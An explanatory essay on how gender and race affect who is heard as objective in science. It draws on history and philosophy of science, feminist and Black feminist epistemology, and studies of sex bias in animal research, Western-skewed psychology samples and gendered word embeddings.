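# Who counts as objective in science: how gender and race affect who is heard as neutral and who as partisan

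## What it means to call a person objective or partisan

Objectivity, a central ideal of modern science, means in everyday use following the evidence without letting one's own wishes, loyalties or background settle the answer. Much of the public's trust in scientists rests on the belief that they do this better than other people. Since at least the 1980s, feminist philosophers and Black feminist thinkers have argued that people attribute objectivity unevenly. They say that colleagues, editors and the public hear white men as speaking from no particular viewpoint, but hear women, and Black women above all, as telling anecdotes, campaigning or pressing a group's special interest. Writers on colonialism make a similar complaint. In *Values and Objectivity*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Koskinen quotes the literary critic Edward Said, who wrote in 1978 that Western historians of the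 Middle East treated Arabs and Muslims as incapable of objectivity and considered themselves objective simply for being Western. The same charge has since come up in technical disputes about facial analysis software and large language models.

The charge bundles together several claims that need different evidence, and part of the confusion comes from the word "objective" itself.

### Results, procedures and people

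The historian Lorraine Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, observed that speakers slide from the "objective truth" of a claim to the "objective procedures" behind it to the "objective manner" of the researcher, as if these were the same. But one can easily be present without another. Suppose a chemist working for a sweetener company badly wants its product to prove safe. She runs a trial in which neither she nor the volunteers know who swallowed the sweetener and who swallowed sugar. The sweetener looks harmless, and rival laboratories repeat the trial and find the same. Her procedure and result are objective, whatever people think of her. A colleague who doesn't care about the outcome can still get a false result from a faulty scale. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, points out that keeping one's wishes out of one's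 reasoning guards against one source of error, and that misplaced trust in an instrument is another.

A method or result is objective if the outcome does not depend on who produced it, which anyone can check by having someone else do the work. A person is called objective when others judge that she follows the evidence and not an interest. They cannot check this by having someone else repeat the work, and they cannot see her reasoning, so they judge by her credentials, employer, manner, and possibly her sex or race.

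### How objectivity came to mean removing the self

Scientists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries judged a report by the skill, character and sometimes social rank of whoever made it, and did not want observers to be interchangeable. Daston gives two cases from the Paris Academy of Sciences. When its members could not reproduce the glowing barometers of the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, even by following his instructions exactly, the Academy's secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than doubt so eminent a man. When many reports described stones falling from the sky, the Academy rejected them because the witnesses were illiterate peasants, although the peasants were right about the meteorites.

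This open ranking of witnesses stopped working in the mid-nineteenth century, when scientists began constantly exchanging measurements with strangers in other countries, whose training differed and whose honesty they could not vouch for. The new ideal was an observer whose nationality, eyesight and habits left no mark on the record. Daston also describes what science lost. Scientists became suspicious of any skill that its owner could not put into words, such as a practiced physician's feel for a pulse, and they left out details that had once been part of an observation, such as whether the astronomer had a head cold.

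*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces a related change through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books of fields such as anatomy and botany. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or composed the typical specimen and took pride in their judgment. Their successors saw such judgment as a temptation to resist. Their watchword was "Let nature speak for itself", and they turned to cameras and self-recording instruments partly because machines could not impose theories on what they recorded. Galison gives two examples of this restraint in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015). In the 1850s, the physiologist Otto Funke drew what he saw through his microscope, including yellowed edges and distorted corners that he knew came from the optics. In 1877, the pathologist Rudolf Virchow told an audience that he had tried for thirty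 years to get rid of his subjective side and had not wholly succeeded. By then objectivity had become a matter of character, a self-discipline that scientists owed to the truth.

Galison compares journalism with science. From the 1830s, American penny newspapers with no party ties made money by selling to readers of every party, and the objective reporter eventually became the one who belonged to no side. In both histories, the objective person is someone who lacks something, a party in journalism or personal quirks in science. But a listener can't observe that a viewpoint is absent, and her failure to notice one may have as much to do with her as with the speaker.

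In the philosophy of science, removing the self took the form of the value-free ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, this ideal holds that scientists should minimize the influence of moral, political and personal values when they gather evidence and decide whether it supports a hypothesis. Such values may still guide which topics they choose and how their results are used. Scientists may also rely at every stage on values like accuracy and simplicity, which seem to bear on whether a theory is true.

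Philosophers of science have rejected this ideal almost unanimously, according to Koskinen. In the best-known argument against it, Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one risks a mistake, and how much risk she should take depends on how bad the mistake would be. Patients die of side effects if she wrongly accepts that a drug is safe, and others die for lack of the drug if she wrongly rejects that claim. Isaac Levi replied that scientists adopt shared standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis at the 5 percent level of statistical significance, so the individual scientist has no moral choice left to make. But the community then makes that choice when it sets the standard, and the standard covers only the last step of research, when a hypothesis is accepted or rejected. Douglas, in work summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia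 of Philosophy, found similar choices much earlier in research on dioxin, where experts disagreed about whether particular samples of rat tissue were cancerous and had to decide which error would be worse.

If this is right, objective researchers have values too, and they differ from partisan ones in how their values affect their work.

### Having a side and having a stake

Douglas distinguishes detachment, which means not treating one's wishes as evidence, from value-neutrality, which means taking a balanced position among the values in dispute. People often confuse the two. Neutrality, in the sense of having no side in a question, is neither necessary nor sufficient for objectivity. A lung specialist who campaigns against smoking is not neutral about cigarettes, but she is objective if she would publish a study that went against her. Someone who doesn't care about the question can still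 be too lazy to read the evidence. Douglas also notes that neutrality is not always a virtue, because the midpoint is a bad position when one end of the range of values is racist or sexist.

When people call somebody partisan, they usually state that she has a side and imply that it determines what she reports.

Listeners often support the insinuation by pointing to a speaker's stake, meaning what she would gain if others accepted her claim. It is often sensible to trust a claim less because of the speaker's stake, and tobacco companies' research is the standard example. But listeners can only take into account the stakes they notice. If the question is whether employers underpay women, a woman gains from one answer and a man may well gain from the other. A listener who notices only the woman's stake will trust the man too much.

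Credibility is the degree to which listeners believe a claim because of who is making it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) holds in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, that hearers have a duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. In the central form of testimonial injustice, a speaker receives less credibility than she is due because the hearer is prejudiced about her social identity.

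Fricker opens with a scene from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, the man she was about to marry. Dickie's father dismisses her: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He treats her suspicion as intuition rather than a judgment based on facts, though he doesn't accuse her of lying. He may sincerely believe that he is helping an upset young woman toward a more objective view. Fricker's account allows for his sincerity, since a stereotype can guide a hearer who has never consciously endorsed it.

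A person can get less credibility than he deserves without being treated unjustly. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow ethicist online, mistakes him for a physician because a medical department employs him, and so gives little weight to his opinions on moral philosophy. The mistake did not come from prejudice, and Fricker calls it an innocent error.

### Changing only the speaker

Mr. Greenleaf could say in his defense that he discounts Marge because she is distraught, and that he would discount anyone in her state. One way to judge this is to imagine Dickie's brother in her place, with the same grief and the same grounds for suspicion. If Greenleaf would have listened to the brother, Marge's sex made the difference.

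The same comparison works as a general test for asymmetries of credibility, in which listeners believe a claim less because of who makes it, even though the evidence and the speaker's stake are the same. A researcher writes one statement with one body of evidence, varies only the speaker's apparent gender or race, and randomly assigns each listener to one version. The speaker's credentials must also stay the same, because they are part of the listeners' evidence. If belief differs between versions by more than chance would produce, the speaker's identity caused the difference. Testing gender and race together takes at least four speakers, because we may not be able to predict how listeners treat a Black woman from how they treat white women and Black men.

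A researcher's stake in a finding is hard to hold fixed when comparing how objective people seem, because listeners may infer the stake from the researcher's identity. They may assume, for example, that a Black researcher has a personal interest in findings about policing and that a white researcher has none. If their real stakes are equal, a resulting gap in how objective they seem still counts as an asymmetry. Experiments are interesting mainly because they can test whether gaps arise this way.

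Even a clean finding that listeners believe a man more than a woman leaves open whether they give her too little credibility or judge her correctly and give him too much. Fricker distinguishes the two, and holds that giving someone too much credibility in a single exchange wrongs nobody as a knower. A researcher looking for testimonial injustice therefore needs an independent measure of how much belief the evidence deserves, and some reason to think the gap comes from prejudice and not an honest mistake.

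A finding of no gap can mislead just as badly, because people can apply to everybody a standard designed with only one group in mind. Douglas describes procedures that yield the same outcome whoever carries them out, as when any grader with the answer key gives a multiple-choice exam the same score. This removes the grader's quirks but not the values of whoever wrote the questions and set the pass mark. Similarly, a journal might refuse every survey with fewer than a thousand respondents. It would treat two authors of different races identically, but a researcher studying a minority of a few hundred people could never publish a survey of them there. Fricker describes a panel of referees with a dogmatic prejudice against one research method. They reject the method from everyone, so changing the author's name would make no difference. Fricker still counts their decisions as a testimonial injustice,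 though an isolated one that does not follow the author into the rest of life.

The test also works only if someone has made a claim. Fricker points out that where custom forbids a woman to contradict a man, he doesn't have to do anything to silence her. She then makes no claim that could be attributed to a different speaker.

### Three claims that often travel together

Much of the argument about gender, race and objectivity moves between three claims as though evidence for one were evidence for the rest.

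- **Credibility:** listeners believe some people less than others on the same evidence. This is the territory of Fricker and of the speaker-swap test.
- **Neutrality:** what passes for neutral is itself a viewpoint. Koskinen cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who in 1987 tied objectivity as a stance toward the world to male dominance as its politics.
- **Position:** a disadvantaged position can give better knowledge of some matters. Standpoint theorists hold a version of this, with the condition that people in that position first work through their experience critically.

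Each of these claims could be true while the others were false. If the staff of a weather service trusted a temperature reading less when a woman reported it, the credibility claim would be true there, even though nobody's viewpoint affected the reading and women read thermometers no better than men.

A country might measure its output by counting only paid work and present the figure as plain arithmetic. The figure would not be neutral, because it would depend on a decision to leave out cooking and child care at home. Even so, critics of the figure might get the same hearing whatever their sex, and people who do the housework might understand national accounts no better than anyone else.

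Suppose hospital cleaners who work nights compare notes, and their position lets them learn better than the managers which wards ignore the hand-washing rules. The managers may believe them at once, and may never have presented their own daytime impressions as neutral. A standpoint theorist would correctly answer that the managers' view was partial all along, but whether anyone mistook it for a neutral view is a separate question about the audience.

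Two of these claims can conflict. MacKinnon's version of the neutrality claim is that objectivity is nothing more than the exercise of power. But Fricker's complaint that Greenleaf believes Marge less than the evidence warrants needs a standard of evidence that holds whoever is speaking. Without one, a critic can say only that he believes her less than she would like. Sally Haslanger's distinction between "assumed" and "genuine" objectivity, which Koskinen also reports, avoids the problem: a standard can serve one group while passing as neutral, and critics can use a better standard to show that it does. Lloyd's (1995) *Objectivity and the double standard for feminist epistemologies* argues in a similar spirit. According to Koskinen, Lloyd was criticizing philosophers who faulted feminist work for falling short of a wholly impartial knowledge that secular philosophy had itself largely abandoned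 as untenable. Objecting to this unequal demand would make no sense for someone who thought that all demands for objectivity were empty.

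## How men and white people became the unmarked default in research

A group is the unmarked default in a field when researchers treat its members as simply human or typical and name only everyone else as a special case. The idea is older than the feminist study of science. In *The Second Sex* (1949), the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir called man the Absolute and woman the Other, meaning that people define women by how they differ from men but don't define men by how they differ from women. In the middle of an abstract discussion, she wrote, men would tell her that she thought something because she was a woman. She could answer only that she thought it because it was true, which took herself out of the argument. She could not reply that they thought the opposite because they were men, since nobody regarded being a man as a peculiarity.

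### Detachment, masculinity and power

Beauvoir's example shows men being seen as people without a position, but it doesn't explain why a detached manner seems masculine. Evelyn Fox Keller, an American physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science, took up that question in her 1978 essay "Gender and Science", which Harding and Hintikka (2004) reprint in *Discovering Reality*.

Keller's answer drew on psychoanalysis. On this account, a baby does not at first tell itself apart from its mother, and it learns that the world contains independent objects through the same process that makes it a separate person. Mothers did nearly all the early child care in the societies Keller had in mind, so a boy who separates from his mother also separates from femininity, and he comes to feel distance as part of being male. Adults then hear a detached manner as masculine, and science attracts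 people who are comfortable with distance. Keller thought science lost something as a result. She wrote a biography of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who studied corn by getting to know individual plants and spoke of having "a feeling for the organism".

The childhood explanation is hard to test, and Daston offers a rival historical one. She argues that scientists came to value detachment when they began exchanging measurements with strangers abroad, a cause unrelated to mothering. The association between reason and men has better support. *Rationality Is Gendered* (2019), a psychology paper, tested a modest version of the philosophers' claim and found that people do link the concept of rationality with men. But they might do so simply because most of the famous scientists they have heard of were men.

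Catharine MacKinnon traces the link between objectivity and men to power. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, she identifies the knower's neutral, distanced stance with the male standpoint and concludes that "to look at the world objectively is to objectify it". By objectifying someone, she means treating a person as a thing for one's own use. She argues, roughly, that men as a group use their power to make women submissive. An observer who then looks at women without taking sides sees submissive people and accurately reports what he sees. Because his report leaves out how they came to be that way, the harm done to them looks like "just the way things are".

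In *Feminism, Marxism, Method, and the State* (1993), MacKinnon argued that the law sees and treats women as men do. In rape cases, for example, a court may acquit a man because he reasonably believed that the woman consented. The court judges his belief by how the situation would look to a reasonable person, which MacKinnon argued meant, in practice, how it looked to a man.

This is a good criticism of one legal standard, but the argument doesn't support its much broader conclusion. An astronomer can measure a star with detachment without subordinating it, and a demographer who counts how many wives own land may be supplying the best available evidence of their subordination. MacKinnon needed such facts herself, and in *Points Against Postmodernism* she attacked theorists who, in her view, had given up on reality.

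### How power comes to look like nature

Sally Haslanger tried to work out how much of MacKinnon's charge is true. Haslanger (2019), in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified*, an essay that first appeared in 1993, was writing at a time when many feminists held that reason was "male" and that feminist theory should keep its distance from it. Her own target, assumed objectivity, is narrower than MacKinnon's and consists of four norms:

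1. **Epistemic neutrality:** if something behaves in a genuinely regular way, take this to be a consequence of its nature.
2. **Practical neutrality:** fit your decisions to the natures of things.
3. **Absolute aperspectivity:** count a regularity as genuine only if you observed it in normal circumstances, your social position did not affect the observation, and you did not influence what you observed.
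4. **Assumed aperspectivity:** believe that the regularities you observe meet these conditions.

The norms work well for houseplants. Someone notices that her ferns die without water, concludes that ferns by nature need it, and waters them. But suppose that a bank director has never promoted a woman. Over twenty years he notices that the women on his staff defer to their male colleagues and never ask to become managers. He assumes that he had no part in this (the fourth norm), so the regularity seems to him to pass the test in the third. He concludes that women are deferential by nature (the first) and therefore promotes none of them (the second). The next year's clerks see that asking is pointless and don't ask, and the director takes this as confirmation of his view.

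His observation is accurate, but he gets the cause wrong because he leaves out his own power. Haslanger objects to the norms because they produce false beliefs about what women are by nature and make any effort at change look futile.

The philosopher Rae Langton argues that the director's belief that the women on his staff defer is true but unjustified. A belief ought to change to fit the world, but here a powerful man has changed the world to fit his belief. Another philosopher, Lina Papadaki, replied that assumed objectivity is to blame for the false belief but not for the true one. That seems right about the bank, since the director did see the clerks defer and lacked grounds only for his explanation.

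Haslanger accepts part of MacKinnon's conclusion. According to a Middlebury College course page on her argument, she distinguishes two ways in which a norm can be gendered. A norm is weakly gendered if following it helps someone succeed in a gender role. Haslanger agrees that assumed objectivity is weakly gendered, because a man who dominates women does better if everyone, himself included, takes their submission as natural. A norm is strongly gendered if following it is enough, in itself or in certain background conditions, to put someone in the role. Haslanger denies that assumed objectivity is strongly gendered. To objectify women in MacKinnon's sense, a man must also desire their submission and have the power to force it on them, and following the four norms gives him neither. A woman who believes that women are naturally submissive follows the same norms without dominating anyone, a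 role Haslanger calls that of a collaborator.

Haslanger doesn't think we should always abandon a norm that serves a bad role. In a country that jails investigative journalists, following the norms of good journalism makes someone a criminal. People there should change the law and keep the norms.

The Middlebury page also includes the objection that the fourth norm is too strong to be a norm of reason. Rational people know that some correlations are spurious, and no competent scientist believes that every pattern she sees reveals the nature of things. Haslanger partly concedes this when she writes that assumed objectivity does not capture a broad range of philosophical ideals of rationality. If so, her argument does not apply to most of what philosophers have meant by objectivity.

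I think the norm is more plausible as a description of habit than as an ideal. Nobody teaches students to assume that their own circumstances are normal. But every researcher has to decide what counts as normal before she starts, including which animals or people will represent the rest, and she can easily do so without noticing.

### Male animals in the laboratory

Biologists have made that choice, and its frequency can be measured. Annaliese Beery and Irving Zucker surveyed animal research published in 2009 across ten biological fields. *How to study the impact of sex and gender in medical research*, a literature review, reports that they found more male-only than female-only studies in eight of the ten fields, with a ratio of 5.5 to 1 in neuroscience.

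Later counts were mixed. *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* repeated the survey with 720 articles from 34 journals in nine of the original fields. By 2019 many more studies included both sexes, but in eight of the nine fields researchers were no more likely than before to analyze their data by sex. *Consideration of sex as a biological variable in diabetes research* found that single-sex studies made up about 40 percent of diabetes studies in 1999, 2009 and 2019, but the share of them that used only males rose from 71.7 to 87.3 percent. Male-only studies therefore rose from roughly 30 to 35 percent of all the diabetes studies surveyed.

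Some papers don't report the animals' sex at all, which leaves the default literally unmarked. *Problems and Progress regarding Sex Bias and Omission in Neuroscience Research* found that this omission was becoming rarer in neuroscience, but the preference for males persisted.

Researchers had a respectable reason for using animals of only one sex. *Unmasking the Adverse Impacts of Sex Bias on Science* traces the habit partly to influential advice from the 1960s to keep animal numbers low and reduce variation by using a single sex. This saves animals and money, but it doesn't explain why researchers usually chose males, since using only females would have saved just as much.

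Researchers also preferred male animals because they believed that the estrous cycle, the hormonal cycle of female mammals, made females more variable and real effects harder to detect. Studies of learning in rats had suggested this since the 1930s. Beauvoir complained in 1949 that men talk of women's glands and forget that their own bodies have glands and hormones too. The belief about female animals has a similar gap, because the estrous cycle is a reason to prefer males only if males vary less.

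Several groups have tested whether female mice are more variable than males. Jeffrey Mogil and Mona Lisa Chanda compared responses to pain in forty strains of inbred mice and found no sex difference in variability. In 2014, Brian Prendergast, Kenneth Onishi and Irving Zucker pooled data from 293 articles that had measured male and female mice without tracking the estrous cycle. Females were not significantly more variable on any kind of trait, and males were more variable on several. Housing mice in groups, which laboratories do routinely, raised variability in both sexes by 37 percent. In 2023, Dana Levy and colleagues used machine learning to classify the movements of mice exploring an open arena, and found that a female's behavior depended much more on which mouse she was than on the stage of her cycle.

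The belief that females vary more is correct for some traits, however. Susanne Zajitschek and colleagues (2020) analyzed 218 traits in more than 26,900 mice and found that males varied more in body form, while females varied more in measures of the immune system. An immunologist could therefore have a sound statistical reason to prefer males. Yet immunology is one of the fields in which researchers have tended to use females, according to *A systematic review of the development and application of home cage monitoring*. Researchers have weaker grounds for preferring males in the fields where males predominate most, such as neuroscience.

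A laboratory that tests only males cannot discover that females would have given equally steady results. Nothing in these counts shows that biologists wanted females to seem unreliable. Convenience and an unchecked belief that females are less steady can explain most of the pattern. Some fields also have their own reasons for using males. Male mice of several common strains, for instance, develop high blood sugar more readily than females, which makes them useful for diabetes research.

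The practice can do harm whatever its origin. *Unmasking the Adverse Impacts* cites eight prescription drugs that American regulators took off the market between 1997 and 2000 because of severe side effects in women. That alone doesn't show that tests on female animals would have caught the problem.

Scientists themselves exposed the male default by counting articles and comparing variances. Wylie, Potter and Bauchspies (2009), in *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, observe that feminists have long used scientific tools in this way while also treating science as a source of inequality. This poses a problem for MacKinnon's sweeping version of the charge but fits Haslanger's narrower one.

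### Which samples need a label

For decades, psychologists have mostly studied Americans. To test whether authors treat these samples as typical of humanity, Bobby Cheon and colleagues (2020) examined more than 5,000 published psychology articles. They found that titles named the country less often when the sample came from the United States than when it came from elsewhere, including other rich Western countries. A study of Americans would thus be more likely to have a title about "memory in adults" than a study of Brazilians would. Andrés Castro Torres and Diego Alburez-Gutierrez (2022) found a similar pattern in more than half a million social science articles, with those about countries in the Global North less likely to name the country in the title than those about the Global South.

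Naming a sample's country in an article's title seems to matter to readers. In *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias*, Kahalon, Klein and colleagues counted titles in four leading social psychology journals and ran two experiments with American and German students. They found that authors named the country more often for samples from outside the rich West, and that articles with the country in the title received less scientific attention.

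There may be an innocent explanation here too. Writers generally mention what readers would not otherwise assume, so if most samples in a journal are American, there is more reason to specify Kenya than the United States. An article about Kenyan land law also has to mention its subject. And American samples may predominate largely because the United States spends heavily on research.

This explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern, but it depends on what readers consider usual. Psychologists get their sense of the usual from their journals, where Americans are common, though only about one person in twenty-five worldwide is American. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan named the overrepresented group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that WEIRD people were often outliers, at the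 far end of the range of human populations. When researchers label only the other samples, readers therefore get no warning about WEIRD samples, where they need it most.

Henrich and his colleagues proposed a version of the speaker-swap test for samples. In a passage quoted in Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?*, they imagined a behavioral science that had studied only the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon. Researchers would worry that its findings didn't hold for everyone else, so Henrich and his colleagues asked why they worried less about a database made up almost wholly of Americans and Europeans. Reviewers had sometimes asked why anyone should care about experiments among the Tsimane.

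The journals' acceptance rates also differ by region. The *European Journal of Social Psychology* accepted 19 percent of 4,932 submissions from Europe, Australia and North America and 8 percent of 951 submissions from elsewhere, according to figures published by the Association for Psychological Science. Prejudice, or differences in funding, training or fluency in English, could produce that gap. We can't determine the cause from these figures, because nobody submitted the same manuscript with addresses in different regions.

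In *Challenging the White = Neutral Framework in Psychology*, Roberts and Mortenson make the parallel argument about race within the United States. They say psychologists often portray white samples as if being white had no bearing on what the participants think, feel or do, and then present the findings as true of all humans. This "White = neutral" framework, as they call it, would explain, for example, why a reviewer might ask for a white comparison group in a study of Black participants but never the reverse.

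Their claim is about how researchers describe samples, which is a separate question from how many white people there are in psychology. Roberts, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Inequality in Psychological Research*, had earlier examined more than 26,000 articles published between 1974 and 2018 in journals of cognitive, developmental and social psychology. Few articles highlighted race, white editors oversaw most of the journals' output, and white authors wrote many of the articles on race. Martin, in *Missing Base Rates as a Cause of Misinterpretation*, objected that the study gave no population figures for comparison. If most people in a country are white, most of its authors will be too, even if editors are fair, so a white majority among authors is not evidence of overrepresentation.

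Martin makes a good point about participant numbers, but it has less force against "White = neutral". A white majority can explain why most participants are white, but not why an author would leave out their race when drawing conclusions about humans. The rule that writers mention only the unexpected could explain the omission in a title, but it is a poor reason to omit race where the author says whom the findings apply to.

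Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, cautioned science writers, himself included, that it is misleading to warn readers about generalizing from Chinese or Brazilian participants while describing American or British research in generic terms.

### "People" and "men" in web text

English has long had words that treat men as the default. The phrase "lady doctor" implies that a doctor is a man unless labelled otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* reports good evidence that readers think more readily of males when they see "he" or "man" used in a supposedly general sense. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for a subtler default in officially neutral words such as "person" and "humanity".

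Bailey and colleagues used word embeddings, lists of numbers that a computer derives for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity runs from -1 to 1, and in this study's example "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". The embeddings came from more than 630 billion words on nearly three billion web pages, collected in May 2017. The researchers compared 30 words for people with 38 words for women and 36 words for men.

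The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average gap was only 0.017 on the similarity scale, but that is almost half a standard deviation (d = 0.465), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for 538 adjectives that describe personality (d = 0.286) and 252 verbs that describe what people do (d = 0.264).

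Bailey and colleagues also expected gender stereotypes to be lopsided. If men are the default, words for men should be associated with all kinds of human traits, and words for women mainly with feminine ones. As predicted, words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women than to traits considered typical of men, while words for men showed no clear difference between the two.

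Bailey and colleagues tested several other explanations for the result. It held when they removed words like "he" that can refer to a person of unknown sex. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women, so frequency did not explain it. The result also held in a separate body of biomedical text and with a different method of computing embeddings. Men presumably write an even larger share of biomedical text than of web text, but the gap was about the same size in both, so the researchers doubt that male writers alone produce it.

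These checks leave one explanation, which is that writers may mention men and women equally often but in different settings. If more of the text about men concerns courts, armies and workplaces, where writers also use words like "individual" and "person", the embeddings of those words would be closer to those of words for men, even if no writer pictured a man when thinking of a person. The gap would then reflect the lives men and women have led, or the parts of those lives that people write about.

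The study's abstract describes the result as a bias in "our species' collective view of itself", although the text was mostly in English. Psychologists generalize in the same way when they leave "American" out of the title of a study of Americans. In the article itself, however, Bailey and colleagues treat other languages as an open question, noting that Spanish marks gender on many more words than English does and Turkish on none. They did not examine race, so their figures cannot show whether "people" in the same text is also closer to white people. They suggest that researchers could study this using first names.

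## What Black feminist thinkers say about whose knowledge is accepted

Anyone who doubted the counts of male animals and American samples could check them by counting again. In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) discussed claims that were harder to check. Universities had long kept most Black women out, and the few who got in wanted to say things about Black women's lives that their colleagues' usual methods were badly suited to confirm.

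The phrase "outsider within" comes from domestic service, which employed nearly 60 percent of working Black women in 1940. A maid saw her white employers' family life up close but never belonged to it. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who took such a job for six months as research, once wrote field notes in a kitchen for ten minutes while her employers behaved as though she weren't there. Collins thought Black women in sociology were in a similar position. As they learned the discipline's theories, they kept noticing that some studies left Black women out while generalizing about "women" or "workers". Others described Black women in ways they didn't recognize, for instance by blaming their poverty on a weak drive to achieve, when the women reading these studies knew how much discrimination their own mothers and grandmothers had faced.

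### Who does the accepting

*The Social Construction of Black Feminist Thought* (Collins, 1989) argues that a community of experts judges new claims to knowledge, and that its members bring with them the assumptions of the groups they come from. The experts also have to stay credible with the wider public, so they can't stray far from what most people already believe. If most of the experts are white men, and the surrounding culture takes Black women to be inferior, a claim that contradicts this belief will look like an anomaly to both the experts and the public, so nobody has to suppress it on purpose. Collins's book *Black Feminist Thought* (1990, revised 2000) adds that white women and Black scholars may enforce the same standards, and that some white men have rebelled against them.

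The exclusion of Black women from universities can sustain itself. Universities deny Black women posts, so the women work out their ideas elsewhere, in ways the disciplines don't recognize. The disciplines then reject the work as not credible, which becomes a reason to deny the women posts. Patricia Hill Collins gives research on Black single mothers as an example of the clash between what Black women know and what the disciplines accept. The mothers talked about job discrimination, inadequate child support, bad housing and street violence, while far too many social scientists, she says, were absorbed by the image of the lazy "welfare queen".

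Collins uses positivism as her example of the standards a Black woman scholar has to meet. She describes it as the attempt to reach objective generalizations by removing everything except reason from the researcher. In her summary, researchers must keep their distance from the people they study, leave out emotion and ethics, and settle disputes by adversarial debate, in which the argument that survives the most attacks wins. A Black woman who studies Black women must therefore treat her own group as an object and defend her findings against people with more money, rank and professional power.

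On her account, positivists reject ethics even as a reason for starting a study. The value-free ideal that most philosophers have in mind is less strict, because it lets moral concerns guide the choice of topic. She also offers a theory of how rejection would work, which she supports with the sociology of knowledge and scholars' experiences, but she gives no count of rejected papers. Psychologists have since tested part of this theory in experiments on how biased Black researchers seem to readers.

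### Four other ways of judging a claim

Collins argues that Black women have long had their own ways of deciding whom to believe, practiced in families, churches and community groups, and she describes four of them.

The first is lived experience. People who have been through something are more believable about it than people who have only read about it. She quotes Hannah Nelson, an elderly domestic worker, who says that "distant statistics" matter less than "the actual experience of a sober person". Nelson specifies a "sober" person, so she isn't proposing to believe just anyone.

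Claims must also hold up in dialogue. Ruth Shays, another of the women she quotes, says of her enslaved forebears that "they made people tell their part many times", because that way you can usually hear a lie. The novelist Alice Walker tested *Mules and Men*, Zora Neale Hurston's collection of Black Southern folktales, by reading it with relatives from the South, and they were delighted.

Under the ethic of caring, listeners value empathy and individual expression, and they take emotion as a sign that a speaker believes what she says. Sixteen-year-old Harriet Jones told her interviewer that she found it easier to talk to him about painful things because he felt sorry about them and would change them if he could. She might have told less to an interviewer who kept the recommended emotional distance. But emotion is evidence only of sincerity, and people are often sincere about claims that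 are wrong.

The last dimension is personal accountability, which means that people must answer for their claims and listeners weigh the speaker's character along with what she says. Collins once asked a class of Black women to criticize a prominent Black male scholar's analysis of Black feminism. The students wanted to know about his marital status, class background and relationships with Black women instead of dissecting his reasoning, and they refused to judge the argument until they knew whether he was an ethical person.

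Collins doesn't accept the idea that the most oppressed group sees oppression most clearly. She calls it tempting, but says that accepting it means assuming that oppressions can be measured and added up. She doesn't think that all Black women use the four criteria, since class divides them. Nor does she tell Black women to give up ordinary research methods. She says that positivism has some useful dimensions and that its rivals are not automatically better, and she describes Black women sociologists who used its tools to show that they were capable scientists. She holds that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought, which is nearly true by definition, and she encourages everyone else to interpret, teach and criticize it.

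Her evidence shows that the four criteria exist, but not how common they are or whether Black women use them more than other people do, because most of it consists of interviews and literary essays that she chose to illustrate them. She also relies on a study of 135 women that included no men for comparison. In the preface to the first edition, she says she deliberately made Black feminist thought look more coherent than she believed it was, because its right to exist was in dispute.

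### Why sexism plus racism is not enough

Collins noted that Black women resemble Black men in some ways, white women in others, and neither group in the rest. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw called this intersectionality, and in her 1989 essay "Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex" she explained why courts repeatedly overlooked it.

In one of her cases, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued the car maker. It had hired no Black women before 1964, and when a recession came it laid off the newest workers first, so all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. The court told the plaintiffs to take their race complaint to another lawsuit and would not let them combine the race and sex claims.

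Suppose a firm hires one in five white men who apply, one in five white women, one in five Black men, and no Black women. White women and Black men do as well as white men, so adding the effects of gender and race would wrongly predict that Black women do too. In Crenshaw's account, adding the two effects can work, because Black women sometimes suffer the same discrimination as white women or Black men, or both at once. But sometimes they suffer discrimination specifically as Black women.

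In a second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. A white woman in her place would not have had to mention her race. White women were the default among women, so a court could hear their complaint as being only about sex.

The same reasoning applies to credibility. A listener may hold a stereotype of Black women, such as the domineering "matriarch" Collins describes, that he doesn't hold of white women or Black men. Scholars have since used intersectionality far beyond employment law, and Pitti and Collins (2025), in *Learning to Think for Ourselves and the Work of Sociology*, discuss the risk that it loses its political content as it spreads.

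### Quieting and smothering

The philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguished in 2011 between silencing that happens when someone speaks, as Marge Sherwood does in Fricker's example, and silencing that happens earlier. The Feminist Wire quotes both definitions in an interview with Dotson. Testimonial quieting occurs when "an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower". In testimonial smothering, the speaker herself limits her testimony to what her audience has shown it can handle.

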